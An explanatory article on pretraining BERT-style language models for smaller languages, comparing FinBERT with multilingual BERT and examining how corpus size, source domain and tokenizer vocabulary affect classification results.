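# Pretrained language models for languages with little text: how corpus size and source affect classification

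## How pretraining on raw text leads to a classifier, and what counts as a small corpus

Text classification means automatically sorting documents into categories, for example news stories by topic, reviews by sentiment, or headlines by reliability. Since about 2018, developers have usually built classifiers in two stages. They first pretrain a language model, which means training a neural network to predict missing words in a large body of raw text, the corpus. This gives the model a general grasp of the language. They then fine-tune it for the classification task by training it further on a much smaller set of texts labelled with the correct categories.

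English has more raw text than any other language. It accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Finnish, Basque and Maltese have much less, and it often comes from a few sources, such as Wikipedia, one discussion forum or parliamentary records. A classifier for such a language may do badly because its model was pretrained on too little text or on the wrong kind, and a low score alone is not enough to tell which.

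### From a headline to a label

Most models for smaller languages copy the design of BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced at Google. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns a text into numbers from which a further layer can read a label. A Finnish sentence that could pass for a headline will serve as the example:

> Suomessa vaihtuu kesän aikana sekä pääministeri että valtiovarainministeri.

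The Finnish sentence means "In Finland both the prime minister and the finance minister change during the summer." It appears on the release page of FinBERT, the Finnish BERT from the University of Turku's language technology group (TurkuNLP, 2019). An English model for financial text has the same name.

Before the network sees the sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and it has to come from a vocabulary that the developers fix before pretraining. FinBERT's vocabulary has 50,000 entries, all drawn from Finnish text. It contains *pääministeri* whole and splits *valtiovarainministeri* into *valtiovarain* and *ministeri*, which is where a Finnish speaker would divide the compound too. The headline comes to 10 tokens, counting the full stop. Google's multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has one vocabulary for the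 104 languages whose Wikipedias it was pretrained on, and it cuts the same headline into 19. *Pääministeri* becomes *p*, *ää*, *minister* and *i*. (The average number of pieces per word has a name, fertility.)

Pretraining is then a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict each of them from the words on both sides. If the program picks *pääministeri*, the model receives the headline with a gap after *sekä* and assigns a probability to each of the 50,000 entries in its vocabulary. The context makes some entries much more likely than others, because *sekä … että* means "both … and" and the other half of the pair is a minister. The program then calculates the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct entry. A probability of 0.2 for *pääministeri* gives a loss of 1.61,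 and a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22. The program adjusts the model's parameters, about 110 million of them in the standard size, to reduce the loss. FinBERT's pretraining took a million such steps, each over a batch of passages.

Fine-tuning texts contain no gaps, so to reduce the mismatch with pretraining, the program puts a blank symbol in only 80% of the chosen positions. It puts a random token in 10% and leaves the original in the other 10%. For FinBERT, Virtanen, Kanerva and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual is not enough*, also hid all the pieces of a word together. Otherwise, *valtiovarain* could stay visible next to the gap where *ministeri* belongs and make the missing piece easy to guess.

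The original BERT had a second training task, judging whether one passage followed another in the source. Some teams with small corpora dropped it. Vilares, Garcia and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *Bertinho*, left it out of their Galician model because later research had found little benefit in it. Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues (2022), in *LuxemBERT*, left it out of their Luxembourgish model because most of their sentences were in no particular order.

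Pretraining needs no labels. The model learns patterns that are common in the text, such as spelling, grammar, which words tend to occur together, and frequent claims about the world, whether or not they are true.

To make a topic classifier, developers add one layer. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and once the sentence has passed through the network's twelve layers, the marker's position holds a list of 768 numbers, *C*. The new layer multiplies *C* by a table of weights *W* that has one row per category, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one:

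*p* = softmax(*C W*ᵀ)

With ten topics, *W* has 7,680 weights, the only parameters that do not come from pretraining. The developers now feed in labelled texts, such as the ministers' headline with the label "politics", and adjust the whole encoder as well as the new layer to make the right label more probable.

Fine-tuning usually needs only a few passes over the labelled set. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning for their results takes an hour or less on a single cloud processor. Pretraining takes far longer. Each version of FinBERT took about 12 days on eight graphics processors, and the twelve-layer Galician model took 30 days on the only graphics card its developers had.

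### Raw text and labelled text run short separately

Luxembourgish is short of both raw text and labelled data. Lothritz and colleagues gathered 130 million words of raw text, then found so few labelled datasets that they had to build several themselves. One of the datasets they tested on contains 1,006 requests to a bank, divided among 28 purposes such as blocking a card. The rarest purpose has 23 examples.

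Finnish, by contrast, ranked 24th among Wikipedia's language editions by number of articles in 2019, and 25th in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by number of pages. Virtanen and colleagues started with 13.5 billion tokens of news, forum posts and web pages, and still had 3.3 billion after removing duplicates, machine translations and other poor text. Hämäläinen, Alnajjar and colleagues (2021) objected to calling Finnish low-resourced, given how much Finnish there is online, and blamed a lack of academic interest in producing good models (*Never guess what I heard... Rumor Detection in Finnish News*).

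The FinBERT team wrote in 2019 that Finnish lacked the annotated data for a broad collection of classification tests like the English ones, and made two topic sets. These needed no annotators because the labels came with the text. The public broadcaster Yle tags its news by subject, and every message on the forum Ylilauta is posted to a board on a topic such as games or fashion. Sentiment labels do not come with the text in this way. The Finnish sentiment set used in *Scaling Laws for BERT in Low-Resource Settings* (Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues, 2023) had about 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, labelled only positive or negative. The researchers converted a question-answering dataset into a test of whether a passage answers a question. They also found no openly licensed Finnish news corpus that kept whole documents together, so they measured masked-word prediction on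 web text instead.

Small test sets make it hard to compare models reliably. If a classifier gets 90% of 1,000 test items right, the random choice of items alone gives that score a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. For the same score on the 159 test items of the Luxembourgish banking set, the margin is nearer five points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

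### A ladder of corpus sizes

There is no agreed size at which a corpus stops being small and becomes adequate. *Not Enough Data to Pre-train Your Language Model?* (Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that a model needs 10 to 100 million words to learn syntax and semantics, and more to learn factual knowledge and common sense. Some well-known models were pretrained on fewer than 10 million words, and others on far more than 100 million.

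| Language | Model | Published size | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | QuBERT | 4.4 million tokens | web collections, religious texts, books |
| Swahili | SwahBERT | 16 million words | news 80%, one forum 10%, Wikipedia 10% |
| Galician | Bertinho | 45 million tokens or words | Wikipedia |
| Luxembourgish | LuxemBERT | 130 million words | news, user comments, web pages |
| Irish | gaBERT | 161 million words | web pages, official texts, fiction, news |
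| Basque | ElhBERTeu | 351 million words | mixed |
| Maltese | BERTu | 467 million tokens | mostly official documents |
| Finnish | FinBERT | 3.3 billion tokens | forum posts, web pages, news |
| English | BERT | 3.3 billion words | Wikipedia, books |
| French | CamemBERT | 32.7 billion tokens | web pages |

Reported corpus sizes may not be comparable, because papers use "token" and "word" loosely. *Introducing QuBERT* (Zevallos, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) counts 4,408,953 tokens of Quechua, and the Basque researchers list the same corpus as 4 million words. The Galician paper reports 45 million tokens in its English abstract and 45 million words (*palabras*) in its Spanish one. In the Finnish count of 3.3 billion tokens, a token is a word or punctuation mark before it is split into pieces. On Wikipedia text, FinBERT's vocabulary splits each of these tokens into 1.43 pieces on average,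 and mBERT's splits each into 1.97. At those rates, the Finnish corpus would come to roughly 4.7 billion or 6.5 billion of the pieces that a model reads.

Differences of that size hardly affect a ranking whose largest corpus is more than seven thousand times the size of its smallest. The order of neighbouring corpora is less certain, and Basque and Maltese could well swap places if all the corpora were counted the same way. Still, every language up to Maltese has at most about a seventh as much text as the first English BERT had, so their corpora can fairly be called small. The Finnish corpus is mid-sized, about as large as that English one and much smaller than the French.

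A single total also doesn't show how many sources the text came from. *gaBERT* (2021) lists six collections, including a national corpus with fiction, news reports and official documents. The Galician corpus is one encyclopedia. For Luxembourgish, about 62% of the sentences come from the news articles, reader comments and radio transcripts of a single broadcaster, RTL. LuxemBERT's developers then doubled their material by adding an equal number of sentences from the German Wikipedia, in which they had replaced common function words with Luxembourgish ones. The 130 million words in the table exclude those added sentences.

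### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of one class's true members that it finds. Hämäläinen and colleagues tested classifiers on 358 factual Finnish headlines and 227 rumours, and their results show why both measures are necessary. One classifier, an older type of network that used separately pretrained word vectors, reached an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 61.2% for labelling every headline factual. Its recall was 94.4% for factual headlines but only 35.6% for rumours, so it missed nearly two rumours in three.

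Recall on its own is easy to inflate, since a classifier that calls everything a rumour finds all the rumours. The F1 score therefore combines recall with precision, the share of the items given a label that deserve it. With TP for the correct assignments of a label, FP for the wrong ones and FN for the members that the classifier missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 applies the F1 formula to the total counts from all classes. When every item has exactly one label, each mistake is one false positive (for the label given) and one false negative (for the label missed), so micro-F1 equals accuracy.

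The recalls imply that the rumour classifier labelled about 338 factual headlines and 81 rumours correctly. Its F1 is roughly 80% for factual headlines and 49% for rumours, so its macro-F1 is 65%, compared with a micro-F1 of 71.6%. The gap between the two can be much wider. *SwahBERT* (Martin, Mswahili and colleagues, 2022) used a Swahili news set with 23,266 articles in six categories, including 10,242 articles of national news and 859 about health. A program that labelled every article "national" would have a micro-F1 of 44% and a macro-F1 of 10%. Urbizu and colleagues report micro-F1 for topic and sentiment in their small-model experiments. FinBERT's developers reported accuracy, but on classes of equal size, where favouring one class does not raise the score.

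### Three uses of the word "bias"

When Hämäläinen and colleagues wrote that Finnish models had learned from "small and biased corpora", they meant the make-up of the text. This kind of bias, called source bias, occurs when some outlets or domains (kinds of text, such as news, law or forum posts) take up more of a corpus than they should for the purpose at hand. RTL's share of the Luxembourgish corpus is an example, which one can establish by counting sentences, without running a model.

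A classifier's lean toward the most common class usually comes from the labelled set. If 44% of the training articles are national news, "national" is a good guess when the text is ambiguous. The rumour classifier seems to be an example, but the uneven classes cannot be the whole cause, because the same network found 71.8% of the rumours when trained on the same headlines without the pretrained word vectors. A third of the distinct words in the training and validation headlines had no pretrained vector, and the researchers suspected this was a cause.

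People outside the field mostly use "bias" to mean social or political slant, where a model treats groups or viewpoints differently when the task gives no reason to. A reliability classifier would be slanted if it marked the news about the two ministers as rumour when they belonged to one party and as fact when they belonged to another. Such a slant may come from the labels, if the annotators shared it. It counts as inherited bias only if source bias in the pretraining text caused it. To show that, researchers need to vary the pretraining text, keep the labelled examples the same, and check whether the errors change.

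### Four explanations for a better score

Comparisons of monolingual and multilingual models on Finnish usually use FinBERT and mBERT. If FinBERT does better on a task, at least four differences could explain the result. Its pretraining corpus is about 30 times the size of the Finnish Wikipedia text in mBERT's. The corpus includes forum posts as well as formal prose, so it may be closer to the domain of the task. FinBERT's vocabulary keeps Finnish words in larger pieces. Finally, all its parameters are used for Finnish, whereas mBERT shares its parameters among 104 languages. Sharing may leave less capacity for Finnish, or it may improve performance on Finnish if something learned from Estonian carries over.

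Comparing the two models directly cannot show how much each of these four differences contributes. An experiment has to change one and hold the other three fixed, by adding more text from the same sources, using the same amount of text from other sources, training a new tokenizer on the old corpus, or adding other languages to the same Finnish text. Amount and domain are the hardest to separate, because a team that has used up one source can only grow its corpus by turning to another. The Luxembourgish team, for example, pretrained on corpora of three sizes. The small one was Wikipedia, the medium one added news and web pages, and the large one also added reader comments, radio transcripts and the logs of a defunct chatroom.

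## Finnish BERT against multilingual BERT on news and forum posts

When the Turku group released FinBERT in 2019, they compared it with mBERT on two topic classification tasks, one of news articles and one of forum posts. FinBERT outperformed mBERT by about 1 to 3 percentage points on news and 5 to 25 on forum posts. Virtanen and colleagues suggested that domain was part of the reason, because FinBERT's corpus included forum text and mBERT's did not. That is plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

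### How the Finnish corpus lost three-quarters of its text

The raw text came from news, an online forum and the web. About 80% of the news was Finnish News Agency (STT) articles from 1992 to 2018, and the rest was from the broadcaster Yle, from 2011 to 2018. The forum text was every post from 2001 to 2017 on Suomi24, one of Finland's largest discussion sites. The web text combined the Finnish Wikipedia, pages from Common Crawl and a crawl of the Finnish internet from 2014 to 2016.

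The team then used a classifier to remove machine-translated and computer-generated documents. Simple rules removed documents with too many digits, capitals or non-Finnish letters, or with very short sentences. The team trained a second classifier on grammar alone, with news as the good examples and the documents rejected by the rules as the bad ones, and used it to remove documents that resembled the bad ones. Finally, the team dropped web documents in which 25% or more of the text was duplicated.

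| Source | Tokens before | Share before | Tokens after | Share after | Portion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.9 billion | 7% | 0.5 billion | 15% | 56% |
| Suomi24 forum | 4.5 billion | 33% | 1.7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| Web crawl | 8.1 billion | 60% | 1.1 billion | 33% | 14% |
| Total | 13.5 billion | 100% | 3.3 billion | 100% | 24% |

Cleaning removed about six in every seven tokens from the web crawl, and Suomi24's share of the corpus rose from a third to half. The number of forum posts fell from 83 million to 15 million, and those that remained were longer, averaging about 113 tokens compared with 54 before cleaning. They are probably also tidier than most forum writing, because news was the grammar classifier's standard for good Finnish.

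The program that turned FinBERT's corpus into training examples can go over the same text several times, hiding different words each time. The team set the number of repeats separately for each source so that news, forum and web text supplied roughly equal numbers of examples. News therefore made up about a third of the examples, compared with 7% of the tokens collected and 15% of those kept. This required repeating news passages more than three times as often as forum passages.

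mBERT's Finnish text, all of it from Wikipedia, is formal prose throughout.

### Two tasks with ten topics each

The news task uses Yle articles with exactly one of ten subject tags: politics, economy, crime, accidents, traffic, health, education, culture, nature or sport. The forum task uses messages of at least ten tokens, posted on ten Ylilauta boards between 2012 and 2014. The boards cover vehicles, games, fashion, television, spectator sports, politics, war, sexuality, the gym and *hikky*, which is for people who have withdrawn from social life.

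Every topic has 10,000 training examples, 1,000 development examples for choosing settings and 1,000 test examples. Random guessing would score 10%. With 10,000 test items per task, the margin of error on a score is less than one percentage point, so these scores are much more precise than those from the small test sets common in Finnish.

The team used the oldest texts for training and the newest for testing. Sampo Pyysalo's *Yle corpus*, a set of scripts for rebuilding the news task, takes the training articles from 2011 to 2015 and the rest from 2016 to 2018. If the team had mixed the years, a classifier could have scored well by memorising the names in a long-running story. The team also made smaller training sets, of 100, 316, 1,000 and 3,162 examples per topic, to see how the models performed with fewer labels.

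Long documents would have put mBERT at a disadvantage. Both models can read at most 512 pieces at a time, and mBERT splits Finnish into more pieces, so it would have reached the limit earlier in the text. The team therefore kept only the first 256 words and punctuation marks of each document. mBERT averages 1.97 pieces per word or punctuation mark, so this came to about 504 pieces, just under the limit. This shortened about a third of the Yle articles.

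As a baseline, the team used fastText, a much simpler classifier that averages vectors for words and for strings of three to seven letters. Its vectors came from Wikipedia text.

### A small lead on news and a large one on forum posts

For each model and training set, the team tried several learning rates and two to four passes over the data, picked the combination that did best on the development set, and averaged five to ten runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the versions of FinBERT and mBERT that ignore capital letters. On both tasks, this version of mBERT did better than the one that distinguishes capital letters.

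| Training examples | News: FinBERT | News: mBERT | News: fastText | Forum: FinBERT | Forum: mBERT | Forum: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 51.2 | 47.7 |
| 3,160 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 63.1 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 69.0 | 64.3 |
| 31,620 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 70.9 |
| 100,000 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 82.8 | 77.4 | 74.7 |

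The choice of model matters little for news once there are many labeled examples. With 100,000 examples, even fastText comes within 2.4 points of FinBERT, so individual words must be enough to identify the topic of most articles.

On forum posts, mBERT scored closer to fastText than to FinBERT at every training set size. With 1,000 examples, it was 3.5 points ahead of fastText and 24.5 behind FinBERT. FinBERT did slightly better with about 3,200 labelled posts than mBERT did with 100,000. On news, FinBERT needed 10,000 labelled articles to match mBERT with 100,000.

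All three methods did worse on forum posts than on news, perhaps because of spam and off-topic messages, as Virtanen and colleagues suggested. A harder task leaves more room for one model to outperform another, so difficulty alone could explain some of the increase in FinBERT's lead on forum posts. But the lead is also larger in relative terms. With 1,000 examples, FinBERT made about 20% fewer errors than mBERT on news and 50% fewer on forum posts. With 100,000, it made 13% fewer on news and 24% fewer on forum posts.

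### Unstable runs with few labels

The gap at 1,000 forum posts may overstate mBERT's weakness on informal Finnish. The version of mBERT that keeps capital letters averaged 45.3%, below fastText, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points between runs. The standard deviation was 3.8 points for the version in the table and only 0.2 for FinBERT. The 12.7-point spread probably means that some runs failed outright.

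Researchers working on English saw the same problem in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT 25 times on each of three samples of 1,000 examples, and many runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as they would have used on the full datasets, only one run failed, so the cause was too few steps rather than too few examples. The Finnish team trained for at most four passes over the data, so a model trained on 1,000 posts got about a hundredth as many updates as one trained on 100,000. mBERT might have done better with more updates.

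FinBERT's scores hardly varied between runs on the same short schedule, so its pretraining had at least made it easier to fine-tune. Unstable runs also cannot explain the 5.4-point gap at 100,000 posts, where both models have a standard deviation below 0.2.

The contrast between news and forum posts also appears in *How Far Can a Few Shots Take?* (Salmela, 2025), which used another method and other multilingual models. It tested the same two datasets with only 8 to 64 labelled examples per topic. The models were five sentence encoders, which give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. One was a Finnish model built from FinBERT, and four were multilingual. With 64 examples per topic, the Finnish model scored 86% on news and the best multilingual one 85%. On forum posts, the scores were 74% and 61%, and repeated runs differed by about a point at most.

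Politics and sport are topics in both datasets, so they allow a comparison of news and forum posts on roughly the same subjects. The table gives F1 scores (%) with 64 examples per topic for the Finnish model and e5-small, a multilingual model of about the same size.

| Topic | News: Finnish model | News: e5-small | Forum: Finnish model | Forum: e5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 82 | 80 | 75 | 65 |
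| Sport | 97 | 97 | 77 | 68 |

The multilingual model is nearly as good as the Finnish one when journalists write about these subjects but clearly worse when forum users do. The style of writing seems to cause more trouble than the topics. One of Salmela's results fits this explanation less well. When the encoders were frozen and only a simple classifier was trained on top, the Finnish model was the worst of the five on forum posts, at 41%. With full fine-tuning, it only tied with the best multilingual model at eight examples per topic and took the lead at 16. Whatever FinBERT had learned from Suomi24 was apparently not much use for classifying topics until the model was fine-tuned.

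### The case for domain mismatch

Virtanen and colleagues argue that mBERT does reasonably well on news but badly on forum posts because of its pretraining text. News is written in formal Finnish, much like Wikipedia, which was in the pretraining text of both BERT models and the fastText vectors. Only FinBERT's pretraining text also included informal Finnish from online discussions. They conclude that developers should make sure a pretraining corpus covers the kinds of text the model will handle, as well as the right language.

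They also pointed out that the forum text in pretraining came from Suomi24 and the test posts from Ylilauta, so that forum text did not include the test posts, though the web crawl might have picked up a few Ylilauta pages. FinBERT could still apply what it had learned about forum language in general, such as colloquial spelling and slang.

The news task has no such separation. FinBERT's pretraining text included the Yle archive for 2011 to 2018, and the test articles come from the same archive, so the pretraining text probably included many of them, without their labels. Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026), in *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, show how well FinBERT already fits the archive. They pretrained it further on several Finnish collections, then trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled texts from each. Pretraining on two samples of Yle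 news raised macro-F1 by 0.5 and 0.1 points, while pretraining on two samples of a recent Finnish Wikipedia raised it by more than 3. FinBERT's loss hardly fell during the extra pretraining on Yle.

This overlap doesn't weaken the domain argument. If pretraining on the test articles helped FinBERT at all, it helped on news, where FinBERT's lead is small. Without the overlap, that lead would then be even smaller and the contrast with the forum sharper. The benefit may have been slight anyway, because Luisto and colleagues found in trial runs that fine-tuning the whole model, as the 2019 team did, removed most of the differences made by extra pretraining.

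### Why the comparison cannot prove it

The two models differ in training details as well as in amount of text, domain, vocabulary and parameter sharing. For example, FinBERT's developers used a newer optimisation method suited to large batches, hid whole words during training and balanced the three sources. Any of these differences could have improved the results on both tasks.

The much larger improvement on forum posts is harder to explain. It could come from the domain of the pretraining text or from the amount. Formal Finnish is fairly uniform, so a model may learn enough of it from Wikipedia alone, whereas slang and misspellings vary so much that each form is rare and takes a lot of text to learn. A corpus 30 times as large would then help most with forum posts. mBERT's vocabulary could also contribute if it breaks colloquial words into even smaller pieces than formal ones. The Finnish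 team counted pieces only on Wikipedia text, so the figure for forum posts is unknown.

Another experiment in the 2019 study shows that matching the domain does not always help. The task was named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, organisations, places and so on in a text. All the labelled training examples came from technology news. On a test set of similar news, FinBERT had an F1 of 92.4% and mBERT 90.3%. On a test set from the Finnish Wikipedia, they had 81.5% and 76.2%. Wikipedia was mBERT's only source of Finnish, yet testing on it gave mBERT no visible advantage. The gap between the models grew from 2.1 points to 5.3, although FinBERT's shortfall from a perfect score was about 22% smaller than mBERT's on both test sets. This is not a clean test of domain, because the web text used to pretrain FinBERT also included Wikipedia.

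### Two partial controls

Some of the same researchers later trained a separate model for each of 42 languages, including Finnish, on Wikipedia alone (Pyysalo, Kanerva and colleagues, 2020, *WikiBERT models*). The Finnish corpus had 97 million tokens, about as much Finnish text as mBERT had, and from the same source. Unlike mBERT, the Finnish model had its own vocabulary and used all its parameters and training steps for Finnish.

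The models were tested on parsing, which means working out which other word each word depends on and in what role. The Finnish Wikipedia model got 90.8% of these right and mBERT 87.6%. Of all the languages in the study, Finnish gained the most from having its own model. In the 2019 study, FinBERT averaged about 93.8% on the two Finnish parsing datasets that have training data, and mBERT 87.7%. mBERT's scores in the two studies are nearly the same, so a rough comparison is fair. It suggests that about half of FinBERT's lead in parsing did not come from extra text or forum posts. Pyysalo and colleagues tested their models only on parsing, and the proportion may be quite different for topic classification.

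The other control keeps the multilingual design and changes the text. In *Beyond the English Web*, Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) sorted Finnish web pages by type, such as news and other narrative, opinion, discussion, or instructions. mBERT had an F1 of 64.8% and FinBERT 73.0%. XLM-R, a larger model pretrained on web pages in 100 languages, had 73.2%, which is level with FinBERT given the variation between runs. A model that covers 100 languages can evidently do well in Finnish if it is large enough and has enough web text. Here too, several things changed together, because XLM-R is a larger network than mBERT and was trained for longer, on more text from a different domain.

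In *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (2019), the Turku researchers stressed that they were testing only the model Google had released, and that a general comparison of multilingual and monolingual training would take far more computing power than they had. According to Luisto and colleagues, later multilingual models have narrowed FinBERT's lead. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) introduced newer encoders for Finnish that match or beat the multilingual ones.

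Testing the domain explanation properly would have required pretraining at least two more Finnish models with the same vocabulary, settings and number of tokens, one with Suomi24 posts and one with more news and web text instead. If the model without forum posts did about as well as the other on news but much worse on Ylilauta, domain would be the cause.

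## Vocabulary or amount of text: a controlled comparison in nine languages

Vocabulary is easier to isolate than domain, because researchers can pretrain two models on the same text with different tokenizers. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, did this to find out why monolingual models tend to beat mBERT. They concluded that a tokenizer built for the language matters about as much as the amount of pretraining text. In Finnish, though, the tokenizer clearly helped on only one of four tasks.

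### How finely a tokenizer cuts Finnish

A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of pieces it produces per word, which is 1 if its vocabulary contains every word whole. The headline about the two ministers has nine words, counting the full stop, and its fertility is 1.11 with FinBERT's tokenizer and 2.11 with mBERT's. Rust and colleagues also measured the proportion of words that a tokenizer splits. In the headline, FinBERT's tokenizer splits one of the nine words and mBERT's splits four.

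Most Finnish text is harder for FinBERT's tokenizer than this headline, so it averages 1.43 pieces per word on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.97 for mBERT. Virtanen and colleagues found in 2019 that mBERT averaged 1.16 on English text, barely more than the English BERT's 1.14. mBERT's vocabulary has 119,547 entries, more than twice as many as FinBERT's, but it contains only 14.3% of FinBERT's entries.

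Each vocabulary entry has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns in pretraining and feeds into its first layer. mBERT's tokenizer cuts *vaihtuu* ("changes") into *vai* and *htuu*. *Vai* is also the Finnish word for "or" in questions, and it has the same embedding in both uses, so the layers above have to use the next piece to identify the word as a verb.

### mBERT against nine existing models

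Rust and colleagues first compared mBERT with existing monolingual models for Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Turkish. The tasks were finding names, judging sentiment, answering questions, parsing, and labelling words by part of speech. They fine-tuned each model three times and reported the test score of the run that did best on the development data.

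FinBERT had one of the largest leads over mBERT, scoring 92.0 to 88.2 on names and 94.4 to 88.7 on parsing. The researchers had no Finnish sentiment data, so the evidence on classification comes from the other eight languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, along with the two advantages a monolingual model might have over mBERT.

| Language | Monolingual model | mBERT | Lead | Much more text? | Much lower fertility? |
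|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 96.0 | 91.4 | 4.6 | yes | no |
| Korean | 89.7 | 86.7 | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 86.4 | 2.4 | yes | yes |
| English | 91.6 | 89.8 | 1.8 | no | no |
| Chinese | 95.3 | 93.8 | 1.5 | no | no |
| Arabic | 95.9 | 95.4 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Japanese | 88.0 | 87.8 | 0.2 | no | no |
| Russian | 95.2 | 95.0 | 0.2 | no | yes |

Across all five tasks, monolingual models tended to lead by more in languages where they had both advantages. The pattern is weak on sentiment alone, where the English and Chinese models had neither advantage but led by more than the Arabic model, which had both.

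Indonesian was the exception. mBERT beat the Indonesian model on all four tasks other than sentiment, for example by 93.5 to 91.0 on identifying names, although the Indonesian model was trained on much more Indonesian text. The researchers suspected that the Indonesian model did worse because, unlike the others, it ignored capital letters. Capitals help to identify names but probably matter little for sentiment, where the Indonesian model had the biggest lead of all.

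### The same text with two tokenizers

To separate text from vocabulary, Rust and colleagues pretrained new models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, using only each language's Wikipedia. They made four models per language:

1. a new monolingual BERT with the tokenizer of the existing monolingual model (for Indonesian, a new one that kept capitals);
2. a new monolingual BERT with mBERT's tokenizer, minus the entries that never occurred in that Wikipedia;
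3. mBERT with the language's own tokenizer and newly trained embeddings;
4. mBERT with its old tokenizer and newly trained embeddings.

The researchers trained the new monolingual models for a million steps. For the retrofitted versions of mBERT, they froze everything above the embeddings and trained for 250,000 steps. They retrained the embeddings even where the tokenizer stayed the same, because extra training on one language could by itself improve the model.

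These are the sentiment results, again as accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Arabic | Indonesian | Korean | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing monolingual model | 95.9 | 96.0 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 92.6 |
| New monolingual, own tokenizer | 95.6 | 96.0 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| New monolingual, mBERT's tokenizer | 95.5 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| Retrofitted mBERT, own tokenizer | 95.4 | 94.6 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
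| Retrofitted mBERT, old tokenizer | 95.6 | 94.6 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 90.7 |
| Original mBERT | 95.4 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 90.0 |

On sentiment, the new monolingual models scored higher with the language's own tokenizer in all four languages, by 1.3 points on average. The existing models, which were trained on larger corpora, scored another 0.7 points higher. Vocabulary therefore helped at least as much as extra text on this task.

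Changing mBERT's tokenizer had less consistent effects. It raised the score by 1.5 points in Korean and lowered it by 0.8 in Turkish. In Indonesian, both retrofitted versions beat the original by 3.2 points, so the gain came from the extra training on Indonesian rather than the vocabulary. Extra training also explains some of the gains behind one of the study's headline figures, that mBERT with a new tokenizer beat the original in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task. In the cleaner comparison, between models that differ only in tokenizer, the language's own tokenizer did at least as well in 38 of 48 cases.

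The team also tried adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model's layers. With adapters and each language's own tokenizer, mBERT averaged 90.7% on sentiment, closing only about a quarter of its gap to the existing monolingual models.

### Where FinBERT's lead came from

The Finnish scores show the effects of three successive changes between mBERT and FinBERT: training the model only on Finnish, changing the tokenizer, and using FinBERT's larger corpus.

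| Model | Names | Question answering | Parsing | Word classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mBERT | 88.2 | 77.6 | 88.7 | 96.2 |
| New Finnish model, mBERT's tokenizer | 90.0 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 97.0 |
| New Finnish model, FinBERT's tokenizer | 89.1 | 79.5 | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| FinBERT | 92.0 | 81.6 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Retrofitted mBERT, old tokenizer | 88.1 | 77.3 | 89.4 | 96.7 |
| Retrofitted mBERT, FinBERT's tokenizer | 88.1 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 96.6 |

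In parsing, FinBERT led mBERT by 5.7 points. Dedicating the model to Finnish accounts for 2.8 of them, the tokenizer for none and the final step for 2.9. This fits the earlier estimate, from the Finnish Wikipedia model, that about half of FinBERT's parsing lead did not come from extra text, and it suggests that this half did not come from vocabulary either. But in question answering, the tokenizer accounts for 2.5 points of FinBERT's 4.0-point lead. On names, FinBERT's tokenizer did slightly worse than mBERT's.

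The final step in the comparison changes more than the amount of text. FinBERT's corpus also included news and forum posts, and most of its training used batches of 1,120 passages, compared with 64 for the new models.

None of the four Finnish tasks is topic classification. If a better vocabulary helps topic classification as much as it helps sentiment classification in the other languages, it would add a point or two. That could explain much of FinBERT's lead over mBERT on news, but only a small part of its lead on forum posts, unless mBERT's tokenizer handles colloquial Finnish much worse than news text.

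### Does fertility predict accuracy?

For each model, Rust and colleagues also calculated how far its fertility fell below mBERT's, how much more training text it had, and how much its score improved. They then correlated the score improvements with the other two differences across tasks, using Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Lower fertility and a larger corpus correlated with better scores to a similar extent. The correlation with fertility was strongest for parsing and question answering, and weaker for recognizing names and tagging word classes.

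This is the weakest part of the study. It ranked few models, as the researchers acknowledged, and the result depended on whether Indonesian was included. When it was, fertility seemed to predict scores better than corpus size did. The researchers attributed this to the Indonesian model that did not distinguish capital from lowercase letters, and they left Indonesian out of their main analysis.

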